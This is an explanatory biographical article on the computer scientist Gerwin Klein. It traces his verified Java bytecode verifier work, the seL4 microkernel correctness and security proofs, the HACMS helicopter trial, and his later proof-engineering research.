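# Gerwin Klein: from Isabelle in Munich to the seL4 proof and Proofcraft

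## Who is Gerwin Klein, and what did he prove in Munich?

Gerwin Klein is a German computer scientist in Sydney who works on mathematical proofs about software. He is best known for planning and leading the proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, meets its specification. The proof was finished in 2009. His profile page at Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, lists him as an adjunct professor and as founder and chief scientist of the company Proofcraft. His first large proofs, which he did earlier in Munich, were about Java.

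### Specifications, proofs and Isabelle/HOL

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must do. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that are tried. These proofs tend to be long and mostly dull, with a separate case for every instruction or situation, and people make mistakes when writing them on paper. An interactive theorem prover is a program in which a person builds the proof and the computer checks every step.

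Klein has used one such prover, Isabelle/HOL, since his Munich years. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which statements can range over functions and sets as well as individual objects. His doctoral thesis introduces it with a toy statement:

```
assumes  ∃x. P x ∧ Q x
shows    (∃x. P x) ∧ (∃x. Q x)
```

The first line means that some x has both properties P and Q. The second means that something has P and something has Q. To prove that the second follows from the first, a person tells Isabelle to use the name y for a thing that has both properties. Since y has P, something has P, and the same goes for Q. Isabelle checks each step against the rules of the logic. If the two lines are swapped, Isabelle will not accept any proof, because the statement is then false. For example, some whole number is even and some whole number is odd, but no whole number is both.

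A small core of Isabelle checks every proof step, so a mistake in the rest of the prover should not let it accept a false theorem. Isabelle cannot check whether the specification describes what people wanted, so people still have to read it.

### From compilers to proofs

Klein grew up in Kulmbach, Bavaria, studied computer science at the Technische Universität München, and came to logic through compilers. On his web page *The story of my life* he credits compiler construction with inspiring JFlex, a scanner generator for Java that dates from 1998. A scanner is the first stage of a compiler and cuts a program's text into words and symbols, and JFlex generates scanners from a list of patterns. His degree work was on user interfaces, and the earliest entry in dblp's bibliography, *Gerwin Klein*, is a 1999 paper with Alfons Brandl on generating adaptive forms. That year he received a Siemens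 Award as one of the university's top four graduates. By then he had already started working on machine-checked proof, which his author profile at The Conversation dates from 1998.

Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's principal developers, supervised Klein's doctorate, which the university accepted in February 2003. *Verified Java Bytecode Verification* (Klein, 2003) deals with the Java bytecode verifier, a piece of software that most Java users never saw.

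Java programs are distributed as bytecode, simple instructions for an imaginary computer called the Java virtual machine. Web browsers and smart cards downloaded bytecode from strangers and ran it, often without asking the user. Java confined this code to a sandbox, away from the hardware and the operating system. But bytecode that could pass off a number as a reference to an object might get around the sandbox, so the virtual machine first checks the code with a bytecode verifier. The verifier must make sure that no instruction receives a value of the wrong type, takes a value from an empty stack or jumps out of the program. A verifier bug that lets a bad program through can make the whole sandbox useless.

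Stephen Freund had already written a 103-page proof on paper for a comparable part of Java in his Stanford thesis of 2000. Klein thought it was exceptional work and most probably sound. But he found slight errors in it, and a reader could learn how many more there were only by redoing the whole proof.

### How the checker works

While a method runs, the virtual machine keeps its working values in a stack and a row of numbered registers. The verifier goes through the method tracking only the types of these values. In the thesis's five-instruction example, class B is a subclass of class A, so every B object is also an A object, and every A object has a field F of type A. At the start, the stack is empty, register 0 holds a B and register 1 holds an integer. The table gives the types just before each instruction, with the intermediate results of the first pass worked out from the algorithm.

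| Position | Instruction | First pass: stack; registers 0, 1 | Final: stack; registers 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Load 0 | empty; B, integer | empty; B, integer |
| 1 | Store 1 | B; B, integer | A; B, unusable |
| 2 | Load 0 | empty; B, B | empty; B, A |
| 3 | Getfield F | B; B, B | B; B, A |
| 4 | Goto −3 | A; B, B | A; B, A |

Load 0 copies register 0 onto the stack, and Store 1 moves the top of the stack into register 1. Getfield F replaces the object on top of the stack with the contents of its field F. Goto −3 jumps back to Store 1, where two paths join. On the path from the first Load 0, the stack holds a B and register 1 holds an integer. On the path from the jump, the stack holds an A and register 1 holds a B.

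The verifier needs one description that covers both. Every B is also an A, so the stack entry becomes A. An integer and an object have no type in common, so register 1 becomes unusable, and any instruction that read it at this point would fail the check. Because the description at Store 1 has changed, the verifier goes through the instructions after it again. This time the jump arrives with an A on the stack and an A in register 1. The description at Store 1 already covers that, so nothing changes and the verifier accepts the method. If the third instruction had been Store 0, the verifier would have rejected the method for taking a value from an empty stack.

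This is Kildall's algorithm, a standard compiler technique from 1973. A successful run produces what Klein calls a welltyping, which gives every position p a description φ(p) other than the error element. In a welltyping, whenever executing the instruction at p from φ(p) leads to position q with result s, s ≤ φ(q), meaning that s is at least as specific as φ(q). In *Verified Bytecode Verifiers* (2003), Klein and Nipkow proved in Isabelle that the algorithm gives a correct verifier under certain conditions, and the thesis has a stronger version of the theorem. Any two descriptions must have a least common generalisation, and no chain of ever more general descriptions may go on forever, which is why the loop has to stop. A more general input must never give a more specific output.

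### What acceptance guarantees

This shows only that the algorithm finds a consistent set of types if there is one. Klein still had to show that consistent types make the program safe to run. He described two versions of the virtual machine. The "aggressive" machine executes instructions without checking their operands, as a fast real one would, and its behaviour is unspecified if an addition is applied to anything other than two integers. The "defensive" machine tests every operand first and stops with a type error if a test fails. The main theorem is that if the verifier accepts a program, the defensive machine, started in the usual way, never stops with a type error. The tests are therefore redundant for accepted programs, and the aggressive machine can run them safely.

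The proof rests on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that the actual values fit the predicted types. Before Getfield F in the example, the prediction is a B on top of the stack, so the real value is either the null reference, which raises an ordinary Java exception, or an object of class B or one of its subclasses. Such an object has a field F, and the invariant also covers objects in memory, so the field's contents fit type A and the next state fits its prediction. Klein had to make a similar argument for every instruction. Method calls and returns were the most complicated because they involve more than one method. For the first and simplest version of the type system, this part of the proof alone took about 1,600 lines.

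He then added features in stages. The version with exceptions was 11,100 lines of Isabelle, and the last version, which also covers object initialisation, subroutines and arrays, was 15,200. Subroutines are blocks of bytecode that several places in one method can share. They were difficult to handle because merging the types of all the callers loses information that may be needed to check the code after each call. *Verified Bytecode Subroutines* (Klein and Wildmoser, 2003) adopted the most general of the known solutions, which the thesis also uses. The verifier keeps a set of possible descriptions without merging them. At Store 1 in the example, it would check the instruction against each description in the set.

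### Lightweight verification

Repeating the analysis until its results stop changing takes time and memory, and many small devices had no verifier. Eva and Kristoffer Rose had proposed shipping some of the results with the code. In *Verified Lightweight Bytecode Verification*, Klein and Nipkow (2001) proved a variant of the Roses' scheme correct, and the thesis generalises it.

The extra information is called a certificate, and it needs an entry only where a jump lands. The example needs one entry, at Store 1, which records an A on the stack, a B in register 0 and register 1 as unusable. The device starts at the top and computes the types after Load 0. It checks that the entry covers them, then continues with the types in the entry. When it reaches the jump, it checks that the same entry covers the types there. One pass is enough, and apart from the certificate the device needs only constant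 memory.

An attacker might forge a certificate by changing the entry so that register 1 holds an A. The device has just computed an integer for that register, and an A does not cover an integer, so the device rejects the program. Klein proved that any program that passes the lightweight check would also pass the ordinary one, whatever certificate comes with it. A smart card therefore does not have to trust whoever made the certificate. He also proved the converse, that every program the ordinary verifier accepts has a certificate with which it passes the lightweight check. The algorithm takes 37 lines of Isabelle definitions, and the two proofs take about 1,000.

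### What the Java model left out

All these theorems are about µJava, Klein's reduced version of Java. It has 22 bytecode instructions where Java had about 200, partly because a single µJava instruction can represent many that the verifier treats alike, such as Java's 41 arithmetic instructions. But µJava also has no interfaces, threads, static methods, access modifiers, double-width numbers or class loading at run time.

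Klein argued that most of these concern the virtual machine and not the verifier. That seems right for threads and access modifiers, which Java mostly checks at run time. The argument seems weaker for interfaces, because they allow two classes to have several common supertypes and no least one. The merging in the example then no longer works, though the version with sets would. Class loading is the more serious gap. If an attacker can get the verifier to confuse two classes from different loaders, type safety fails. µJava excludes this problem by assuming that all classes are present from the start, as on a smart card.

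Klein proved his own verifiers correct. Isabelle generated them from his definitions as prototypes in ML, a functional programming language. He did not prove anything about the verifier that Sun Microsystems shipped with Java.

### From source code to bytecode

By 2006 Klein was at National ICT Australia in Sydney, where Nipkow spent a sabbatical. Klein and Nipkow's *A Machine-Checked Model for a Java-Like Language, Virtual Machine and Compiler* covers every stage from source text to running bytecode in a single model. Earlier models had mostly treated one layer in depth and ignored the others. They called the language Jinja, for "Jinja is not Java".

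Their compiler first replaces the names of local variables with register numbers, then turns each expression into instructions. Assigning 42 to variable 1, for example, produces Push 42, Store 1 and Push Unit, where Unit is a dummy result. They proved that if a method in the source program finishes, the compiled method finishes with the same objects in memory and the same exception, if any. They also proved that the compiler turns well-typed source into well-typed bytecode.

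The converse is not proved, so as far as the theorem goes, a source program that runs forever could compile to one that stops. Klein and Nipkow state that they had not ruled this out. Jinja is also smaller than µJava in some ways. It has no arrays or method overloading, though Nipkow had formalised overloading elsewhere, and its only binary operators are equality and addition. Like µJava, it lacks interfaces and threads.

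The paper's motto is "What you see is what we proved!", and Isabelle generated most of its printed definitions and theorems from the checked files. Klein and Nipkow justified this effort by citing published formulas that were plainly wrong, including one of Nipkow's own from 1991. They expected machine checking to matter most when a model changes, because a change in one part sooner or later disrupts another and a prover can rerun all the proofs. Jinja's proofs have long been rerun in this way. Jinja entered the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle developments, in 2005, and the archive's document for it is dated May 2024 (Klein and Nipkow, 2024).

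### The prize, and the link to the kernel

In 2004 the German informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, gave Klein its prize for the best doctoral thesis of 2003. According to Trustworthy Systems, the prize covered theses from Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

Like the seL4 proof, the thesis uses Isabelle/HOL and depends on an invariant that somebody has to find and then check against every operation of the system. Klein proved that the aggressive and defensive machines, two descriptions of one system, are equivalent as long as no type error occurs. The seL4 proof would also connect descriptions of one system, at different levels of detail. In Munich, though, Isabelle had generated the verified programs from Klein's own definitions, while the seL4 proof had to extend to C code that programmers had written by hand.

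## How did Klein's team in Sydney prove the seL4 kernel correct?

By September 2004, Klein was in Sydney at National ICT Australia (NICTA), a new research centre funded by the Australian government. That month he and Harvey Tuch, a doctoral student, published a paper on verifying part of a kernel called L4. It is the earliest of Klein's papers listed on Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. Gernot Heiser, a professor of operating systems at the University of New South Wales, had joined NICTA on secondment in March 2003 to build a research group, according to his *Abbreviated Curriculum Vitae*. Klein's knowledge of how to run a large proof in Isabelle complemented the group's knowledge of building kernels.

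### Why a microkernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault there can undermine every program on the machine. Linux has millions of lines of code and runs its file systems and device drivers in this mode. A microkernel keeps only the basic mechanisms in this mode, such as running threads, passing messages and controlling access to memory. File systems and drivers run outside it, like ordinary programs.

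Programs on a microkernel have to send messages to get services that a larger kernel provides directly, which made early microkernels slow. In 1993 Jochen Liedtke's L4 passed messages 10 to 20 times faster than its contemporaries, according to seL4's *History*. L4 was also small, at about 10,000 lines. In *Operating System Verification for Real Use*, Heiser (2008) wrote that this was roughly the most code a full proof could cover, adding "so they tell me".

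People had tried to verify kernels since the 1970s. A team at UCLA finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years, and the simplifications it needed made its kernel about ten times slower. In 2005 Tuch, Klein and Heiser argued in *OS Verification -- Now!* that it was time to try again, because theorem provers had matured and small, fast kernels had become popular. Model checking, which explores a system's possible states automatically, could handle only fairly simple properties of real kernel code. An interactive proof can cover any number of states, and building one also shows a person why the system is correct.

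They had already tried the idea on about 5% of L4's source code, the part that maps memory into programs' address spaces. This took about 1.5 person-years and 14,000 lines of proof scripts, and it revealed ambiguities in the L4 manual and an inconsistency that might have become a security problem. Tuch had come from kernel development and was doing useful proofs in Isabelle within two months. Tuch and colleagues estimated that verifying all of L4 would take about 20 person-years, compared with perhaps 5 to 10 to build such a kernel.

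### Who did what

The one-year pilot led to a three-year project, L4.verified. Heiser wanted a kernel fit for commercial use, no more than 10% slower than the fastest L4 kernels. L4's handling of kernel memory could break the isolation between programs, so the group designed a new kernel, seL4, while the verification was under way.

Kevin Elphinstone led the design and implementation of seL4, while Klein led the specification and proof. Heiser credits Klein with the project plan and with building a team of up to ten people across two cities. Heiser had set up the research group and defined its goals, and Trustworthy Systems' *Acknowledgements* calls him "chief visionary and our most demanding customer". The same page lists Klein's contributions as leadership, management, proofs and optimism.

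Klein planned and led the proof, but the main paper has thirteen authors, and others built much of the technical foundation. Tuch built the model of C's memory, and Michael Norrish got Isabelle to read C programs. Thomas Sewell, the chief verification engineer, built the framework for the first refinement proof, and Simon Winwood built the one for the C refinement proof. Philip Derrin worked on the kernel's design, code and proof.

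### Three descriptions of one kernel

Kernel developers usually start from the hardware, while people who do proofs prefer to start from a simple abstract model. *Towards a Practical, Verified Kernel*, by Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues, describes how the two groups compromised on Haskell, a functional programming language that is close to Isabelle's logic and that most of the kernel developers knew.

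The developers first wrote a prototype of seL4 in Haskell and connected it to a hardware simulator so that real programs could run on it. This exposed awkward parts of the design before anyone had written the C version. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle, where it became the executable specification, which describes how the kernel works, including its data structures. Above it, the verification team wrote a shorter abstract specification, which describes what each operation does but not how.

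The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C. Running the Haskell version would have meant trusting Haskell's runtime system, which is much bigger than seL4 and pauses at unpredictable times to reclaim memory. Handwritten C could also be much faster.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) gives the size of each description and uses the scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, as an example.

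| Description | Size | Which thread runs next? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, from 5,700 of Haskell | The first runnable thread found, searching from the highest priority down |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | The same thread, found through arrays and pointers |

An error in translating the Haskell into Isabelle would do little harm, because the proof is about the translated version and the C code. The translation from C matters much more, because an error there would make the theorem about a different program. The team therefore defined the meaning of a large part of C in detail, including memory, which they modelled as a function from addresses to bytes. The programmers had to avoid some features of C, such as `goto` and pointers to local variables.

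### What refinement means

Refinement means that everything the more concrete program can do is allowed by the more abstract one. The team proved it by forward simulation. Let σ be a state of the abstract machine and s a state of the concrete one, and let R(σ, s) mean that the two states match. The team had to find a relation R for which this holds:

```
if    R(σ, s)  and the concrete machine can go from s to s′
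then  the abstract machine can go from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′)
```

Whenever the two machines are in matching states and the concrete one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step that makes them match again. If they also start in matching states, this holds for any number of steps, so every run of the concrete machine has a matching run of the abstract one. The abstract machine may have runs that the concrete one lacks, since a specification may allow behaviour that the code never produces.

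Suppose a motor controller with priority 200 is waiting for a message, while a logger with priority 100 and a display with priority 50 are ready to run. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick the logger, the display or the idle thread. The executable specification searches the queues from the highest priority down. If the search finds the motor controller in a queue, it removes that thread, which cannot run, and goes on to the logger. The proof matches this choice to the abstract step that picks the logger. If the search could have picked the motor controller, no abstract step would have matched and the proof would have failed.

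In C, the queues are lists joined by pointers. They repeat information the kernel already stores about each thread, so the copies must agree. When a program changes the display's priority from 50 to 150, for example, the C code must remove the display from its old queue and add it to the new one. If a programmer forgot to add it to the new queue, the C queues would no longer match those in the executable specification, and the proof would fail at that function.

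The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Together, these proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification, which is what functional correctness means here. In the model, user programs can make any change to data they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. The proof also shows that every kernel call finishes and that the C code never follows a null pointer.

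### The invariants

Most of the work went into invariants, as in Klein's thesis. The team proved more than 150 of them, which took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement step. Some are simple, such as the one stating that the idle thread is always idle. The harder ones are needed to show why a shortcut in the code is safe.

The kernel takes one such shortcut when it reuses memory. A program on seL4 can use an object only through a capability, a token held by the kernel that gives access to it. A capability for a block of free memory lets a program turn the block into kernel objects, such as threads. Before the kernel can reuse the block, it must check that nothing still refers to the old objects. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel keeps a tree in which each capability sits below the one it came from, and checks only whether the block's capability has anything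 below it.

Suppose no capability sits below the block's own capability. Three invariants then imply that the block is safe to reuse. First, any object that contains references to other objects has a capability somewhere. Second, the capability for any object inside the block sits below the block's own. So no object in the block contains references. Third, if object x refers to object y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x. Since the objects in the block hold no references, nothing can refer to them.

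### The last "sorry"

Isabelle lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on as if the theorem were proved. The team stated hundreds of theorems this way so that several people could work in parallel, and it used the number of sorries as a rough measure of progress. The number sometimes rose when somebody found that the proof needed another property. In 2008 Heiser expected the C proof to be finished by that December. The team removed the last sorry on 29 July 2009.

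### Cost

The proof took about 20 person-years, the same as the 2005 estimate. About 9 of these went into tools, libraries and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the seL4 proof itself. The first refinement step took 8 person-years and the second less than 3. Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype, took another 2.2. Klein and colleagues thought a team could verify a similar new kernel in about 6 person-years.

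The usual figure for the proof's size is 200,000 lines of Isabelle. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his microkerneldude blog, Heiser objects that this includes machine-generated proofs, and that people wrote 165,000 lines. Of these, 110,000 belong to the first refinement step and 55,000 to the second.

Klein also argued that the proof was cheap compared with conventional security certification. His December 2009 article *Correct OS kernel?* put the proof's cost at no more than $6 million. Certification at a high level would have cost about $87 million, by an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the same rule as $1,000 per line, which would lower that to $8.7 million and remove most of the saving. The lower rate may well be a slip, since Heiser's slides and the main paper both have $10,000. With either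 rate, the comparison is between an actual cost and an estimate, because nobody had put seL4 through certification.

Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. But a new kind of capability that made replies to messages faster broke many invariants and took about a person-year to verify, though it changed less than 5% of the code.

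### Bugs and speed

Before the C proof began in earnest, testing, a static analysis tool and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code. By then the kernel ran well enough for everything the students wanted to do. The proof found another 144 bugs. Most were typing mistakes, misread specifications or places that somebody had forgotten to update, but Klein writes that almost all of them could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. In one case, the hardware used 0xFF to signal no interrupt, but one place in the code checked for zero.

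None of the C bugs was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first refinement step had already caught those. Klein also counts about 150 problems in the design and another 150 in the specification, for a total of about 460 including the C bugs.

On the team's test board, sending a message one way took 224 processor cycles in seL4 and 206 in a commercial L4 kernel with handwritten assembly code. seL4 was therefore about 9% slower, which met Heiser's target. But in 2009 the verified code did not yet include the fast path that gave this result. Klein and colleagues acknowledged this and said that their method could handle it.

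### What the proof assumed

Klein and colleagues opened their conference talk with a slide that promised "0 bugs" and had a footnote, "conditions apply". The main conditions were these:

- The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly.
- About 600 lines of assembly code are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and some direct access to the hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper starting state. The proof therefore covers about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C.
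- The hardware works as described, and the kernel manages its caches and address translation correctly.

The proof also applied to only one type of ARM processor, with a single core. It was weaker for the kernel's own use of virtual memory, because the team proved the conditions it thought necessary but Isabelle could not check that the list was complete. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, which the group updated later, adds that devices able to write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly. Such a device could otherwise overwrite the kernel.

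Later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but in 2009 critics could still point to a long list of assumptions. In *Provably correct microkernel (seL4)*, Epstein (2009) told a mailing list on secure programming that the consensus elsewhere was that the work was interesting but "not practically useful", and cited the caveats without remembering what they were. Klein answered this kind of criticism by saying that "each proof has to stop somewhere". That seems fair, since the assumptions are specific and other methods have to make most of them too. Both attackers and reviewers can use the list to see where to look for weaknesses.

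### What if the specification is wrong?

Even if all the assumptions hold, the specification may not describe what people want. Klein and colleagues concede that, as a cynic might say, the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the abstract specification is easier to reason about than the C code and a third as long when both are written in the same notation.

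In *Correct OS kernel?*, Klein similarly argues that the proof takes the C code "out of the equation", so people only have to test the specification and the models against their expectations, which is much easier than testing the code. He also lists errors that the proof rules out, including buffer overflows and null pointer accesses. On whether the team had proved seL4 secure, he writes "Not yet, really", because security first needs its own definition.

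This answer is good enough for low-level errors such as buffer overflows, which are errors whatever the kernel is for and which the proof excludes. It is only partial for errors about what the kernel should do. The abstract scheduler may pick the idle thread even when other threads are ready, so a kernel that always idled would satisfy that part of the specification. The real kernel does not do this, but one has to read the longer executable specification to know that. The roughly 150 problems in the specification also show that experts make mistakes at this level. The proof could expose a mistake only if it clashed with another layer or broke an invariant, so it could not expose a misunderstanding that all the layers shared.

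Testing the specification helps, but tests can miss errors. In the same article, Klein gives the example of a single line of C that divides one number by another. Two tests together run every part of the line and both pass, yet it can still divide by zero in two ways. It is stronger to prove that the specification has the properties people care about, for example that a program cannot change data without permission. The team had already proved a result of this kind about a separate, simpler model of seL4's access control. When Klein wrote the article, the team was still working to connect that model to the verified specification.

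## What did Klein do after the 2009 proof, and what honours followed?

Klein spent the next decade extending the proof and helping others use it. He began with security, which the 2009 theorem did not cover. In *Provable Security* (2011), Klein, Murray and colleagues wrote that security proofs for operating systems had been "in the too hard basket long enough". During these years the group's employer, NICTA, became part of Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO.

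### Integrity

Integrity means an application cannot change data without authorisation. In a news item from Trustworthy Systems, Klein gives the example of a car in which the component that has access to the brakes runs alongside the entertainment system. An attack on the entertainment system must not affect the brakes.

seL4 controls access through capabilities, and a large system can have hundreds of thousands of them. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), a paper Klein co-wrote, therefore stated their theorem in terms of a simpler policy. A policy is a graph with a node for each component and arrows for rights such as Read, Write and Send.

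Their example is a box that connects one terminal to either of two networks, A and B, which have different levels of secrecy. An untrusted copy of Linux acts as the router. When the user switches networks, a small router manager destroys the router and starts a fresh one. While the terminal is using B, the policy has no arrow from the router to A. In simplified form, the theorem is:

```
if    all authority in state s is within the policy
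and   the running component causes a step from s to s′
then  all authority in s′ is within the policy       (authority confinement)
and   the policy allows that component to make
      every change between s and s′                  (integrity)
```

Without authority confinement, integrity would give little protection, because the router might later acquire a capability for A. Since s′ meets the first condition again, the theorem also applies to the next step and every later one.

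The policy must also keep the running component separate from the others. That component must not have complete control over another one or exchange capabilities with a component it is supposed to be separate from. The router meets these conditions. The router manager does not, because it can reach every network, so somebody has to verify its code separately. This is still worthwhile, since the manager is far smaller than Linux.

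Sewell and colleagues proved all these properties for the abstract specification, and refinement extends them to the C code. As far as they knew, nobody had proved such properties for the code of a high-performance kernel before.

### Confidentiality

Two years later Toby Murray, Klein and colleagues proved confidentiality, which means that an application cannot learn information without authorisation. The proof has to compare two runs of the system, whereas integrity concerns only one. The kernel keeps groups of programs, called partitions, separate from each other. Suppose two runs are identical except for a password stored in one partition. Another partition that has no permission to receive information from the first must see the same things in both runs, because any difference could reveal something about the password.

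This property is called noninterference. The team proved an "intransitive" version, in which a policy can allow information to take one route and forbid another. For example, a policy might let payroll data reach the network through an encryption component but not directly. The proof assumes that all applications are malicious and working together, and that the attacker knows the code and configuration of the whole system.

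Refinement does not preserve every definition of secrecy. The scheduler in the 2009 abstract specification could pick any runnable thread, so it would have allowed C code that chose a thread based on a password. The team used a definition that refinement does preserve, and added a scheduler that switches between partitions on a fixed timetable. They could then work on the abstract specification instead of the C code, which they estimated took about a tenth of the effort.

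The theorem holds only for systems set up under tighter restrictions than integrity requires. Devices must not access memory directly, and programs must keep checking devices because the kernel may not pass interrupts to programs. Partitions can communicate through shared memory and one-way notifications, but not through seL4's ordinary messages, because a sender that waits for the receiver also learns something about the receiver. The team found no leak that forced them to change the kernel's code, but they did find some less obvious operations to forbid between partitions, including certain capability deletions.

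### From C to the binary

Processors run machine code, and until 2013 all the seL4 theorems assumed that the compiler had translated the C correctly. The confidentiality paper from May 2013 still lists this assumption, but in June Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein published a way to remove it.

They used translation validation, which checks the compiler's output without proving the compiler correct. A compiler may keep a value in a register or reorder two steps to make a program faster, so the check has to establish that the machine code still does what the C code does. Each check covers one binary, so anyone who compiles the kernel differently has to run it again.

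With this step, the proofs formed a chain from the abstract specification to the machine code, and the security theorems extended to that code too. The first version was for ARMv7 processors. The group later did the same for RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

The team also verified the fast path for messages, which was not part of the code verified in 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, lists this proof among its results.

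### What was still unproved

In October 2019, Heiser's *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* still listed three limitations. Two of them, the unverified start-up code and the treatment of caches and address translation, went back to 2009. The third was that the proofs did not rule out timing channels.

A timing channel lets one program learn about another from how long something takes. The model behind the confidentiality proof omits the hardware's detailed timing, so the theorem cannot exclude such leaks. The new scheduler introduced one example. The kernel does not respond to interrupts while handling a call, so a call made just before the end of a partition's time slice could delay the next partition. The kernel could refuse calls near the end of a slice, but that would require a limit on how long a call can take. The group established such limits for an ARM11 processor in other work.

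In 2013 Klein and colleagues argued that ordinary modern hardware could not fully prevent timing channels, and that they could at best be slowed. In 2019 he, Heiser and Murray published *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, a workshop paper on kernel mechanisms that prevent these channels.

### The helicopter

The best-known practical trial of seL4 was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that could fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional security testers hired by DARPA gained enough control of the original version that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe what happened next in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018).

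The helicopter had a flight computer, which did the actual flying, and a mission computer, which talked to the ground station and handled camera-based navigation. The mission computer originally ran one large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of moving it to seL4, which the article presents in simplified form as four steps:

1. They put the whole system, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This did not make it any safer, but it made the next step possible.
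2. They split the system into several virtual machines with narrow connections between them, and moved the shared network access into a component of its own.
3. They rewrote the mission manager, the encryption and the link to the ground station as small components that ran directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux.
4. They analysed the security of the whole system, using what they knew about each component and the connections between them.

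Some of the rewritten code had no correctness proof. The engineers wrote the critical components in Ivory, a language that rules out many memory errors but does not guarantee that a program behaves correctly. The network component was ordinary C. An attacker who took it over could change or add network packets, but could not forge a command, because the ground station's traffic was encrypted.

A running system also has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities that a diagram of boxes and arrows does not show. The group's component platform, CAmkES, generates the configuration from a description of the components, along with an Isabelle proof that the two match, so engineers do not have to set up every capability by hand.

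For the final trial, the red team received all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and full administrator rights on the camera's Linux system, as if an earlier attack on it had already succeeded. They could not get from there into the other components. They could at most send false data to the mission manager, which checked what it received. In February 2017 the helicopter flew its course near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack. The safety pilot on board did not touch the controls.

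This was a demanding test of isolation, since the attackers started inside the system and knew how it worked, but it did not prove that the helicopter was secure. Klein and his co-authors acknowledge that the link between the kernel theorems and the security analysis of the whole vehicle was informal. CAmkES could generate proofs for only one type of connection, and the proof about system start-up covered a model of the start-up program, not its code. The method also works only when separating components is enough to provide the desired security. It would help much less if safety depended on a large component behaving correctly.

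The article ends by claiming that people can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. That may be true for the next project, but HACMS had already paid for many of the tools. The programme also put seL4 on an autonomous US Army truck, according to Andronick (2019).

### Proof engineering

By this time the proofs had become a maintenance problem. They grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to nearly a million, according to Trustworthy Systems, and they needed updating for new kernel features, new processors and new versions of Isabelle. Isabelle rejects a proof that a change has broken, so nobody relies on an outdated proof by accident, but somebody still has to repair it.

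Klein argued that proofs as large as seL4's need a discipline of their own, as large programs need software engineering. A 2012 paper on managing large proofs, which he wrote with Timothy Bourke, Matthias Daum and Rafal Kolanski, won a best paper award at a conference on computer mathematics. He presented his argument in *Proof Engineering Considered Essential* at the Formal Methods symposium in Singapore in April 2014. *Proof Engineering*, an account by his group, Trustworthy Systems, describes the work in software management terms, with clients, deadlines, staff training and technical debt. The group also built tools to reduce the work. AutoCorres simplifies C programs after their translation into Isabelle, and Eisbach lets people write their own automated proof procedures.

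To estimate costs, a manager also needs to know roughly how long a proof will be before anyone has written it. In a 2015 paper for the International Conference on Software Engineering, Daniel Matichuk, Klein and colleagues looked for an early indicator of proof length. They studied about 15,000 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other large developments in the Archive of Formal Proofs. For each lemma, they compared the size of the statement, including the definitions it depends on, with the length of its proof.

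Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large needs a proof about four times as long. Earlier work by the group had found that effort rises roughly in proportion to proof length. Together, the two results suggest a way to estimate the effort a proof will take from the size of its statement.

The estimate requires a formal statement, so it cannot help much before somebody has written the specification. It describes a trend over thousands of lemmas, and any single lemma may be far from the curve. Fermat's last theorem, for example, is very short to state but has an enormous proof. Proofs about software seem more regular, but all the data came from Isabelle, and a different prover or a less experienced team might have a different curve.

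### Teaching at UNSW

Klein also held a position at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). His Trustworthy Systems profile lists him as both an adjunct professor and a conjoint full professor, titles for people whose main job is elsewhere. It also lists eight doctoral theses he supervised, from Harvey Tuch's in 2008 to Hira Taqdees Syeda's in 2019.

Much of the work in this section overlaps with those theses. David Greenaway (2015) wrote about simplifying C code for proofs, Matthew Fernandez (2016) about verifying a component platform, and Sewell (2017) about translation validation. Matichuk (2018) worked on automation for proof engineering. Kolanski (2011) and Syeda studied how to reason about programs when the hardware translates their memory addresses, and Andrew Boyton (2014) wrote about secure architectures on a verified microkernel.

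In 2014 Klein and Nipkow, his former supervisor, published the textbook *Concrete Semantics*. The first part teaches Isabelle. The second uses it to define a small programming language and prove things about it, including the correctness of a compiler and of methods for analysing programs. Students do a smaller version of the work Klein did on Java in his thesis.

### Honours for seL4

The main awards for seL4 all went to a team:

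| Year | Award | Awarding body | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Best paper | Symposium on Operating Systems Principles | The 13 authors of the main seL4 paper |
| 2011 | TR10, a list of ten emerging technologies | MIT Technology Review | The seL4 project |
| 2019 | Hall of Fame Award | SIGOPS, ACM's operating systems group | The same 13 authors |
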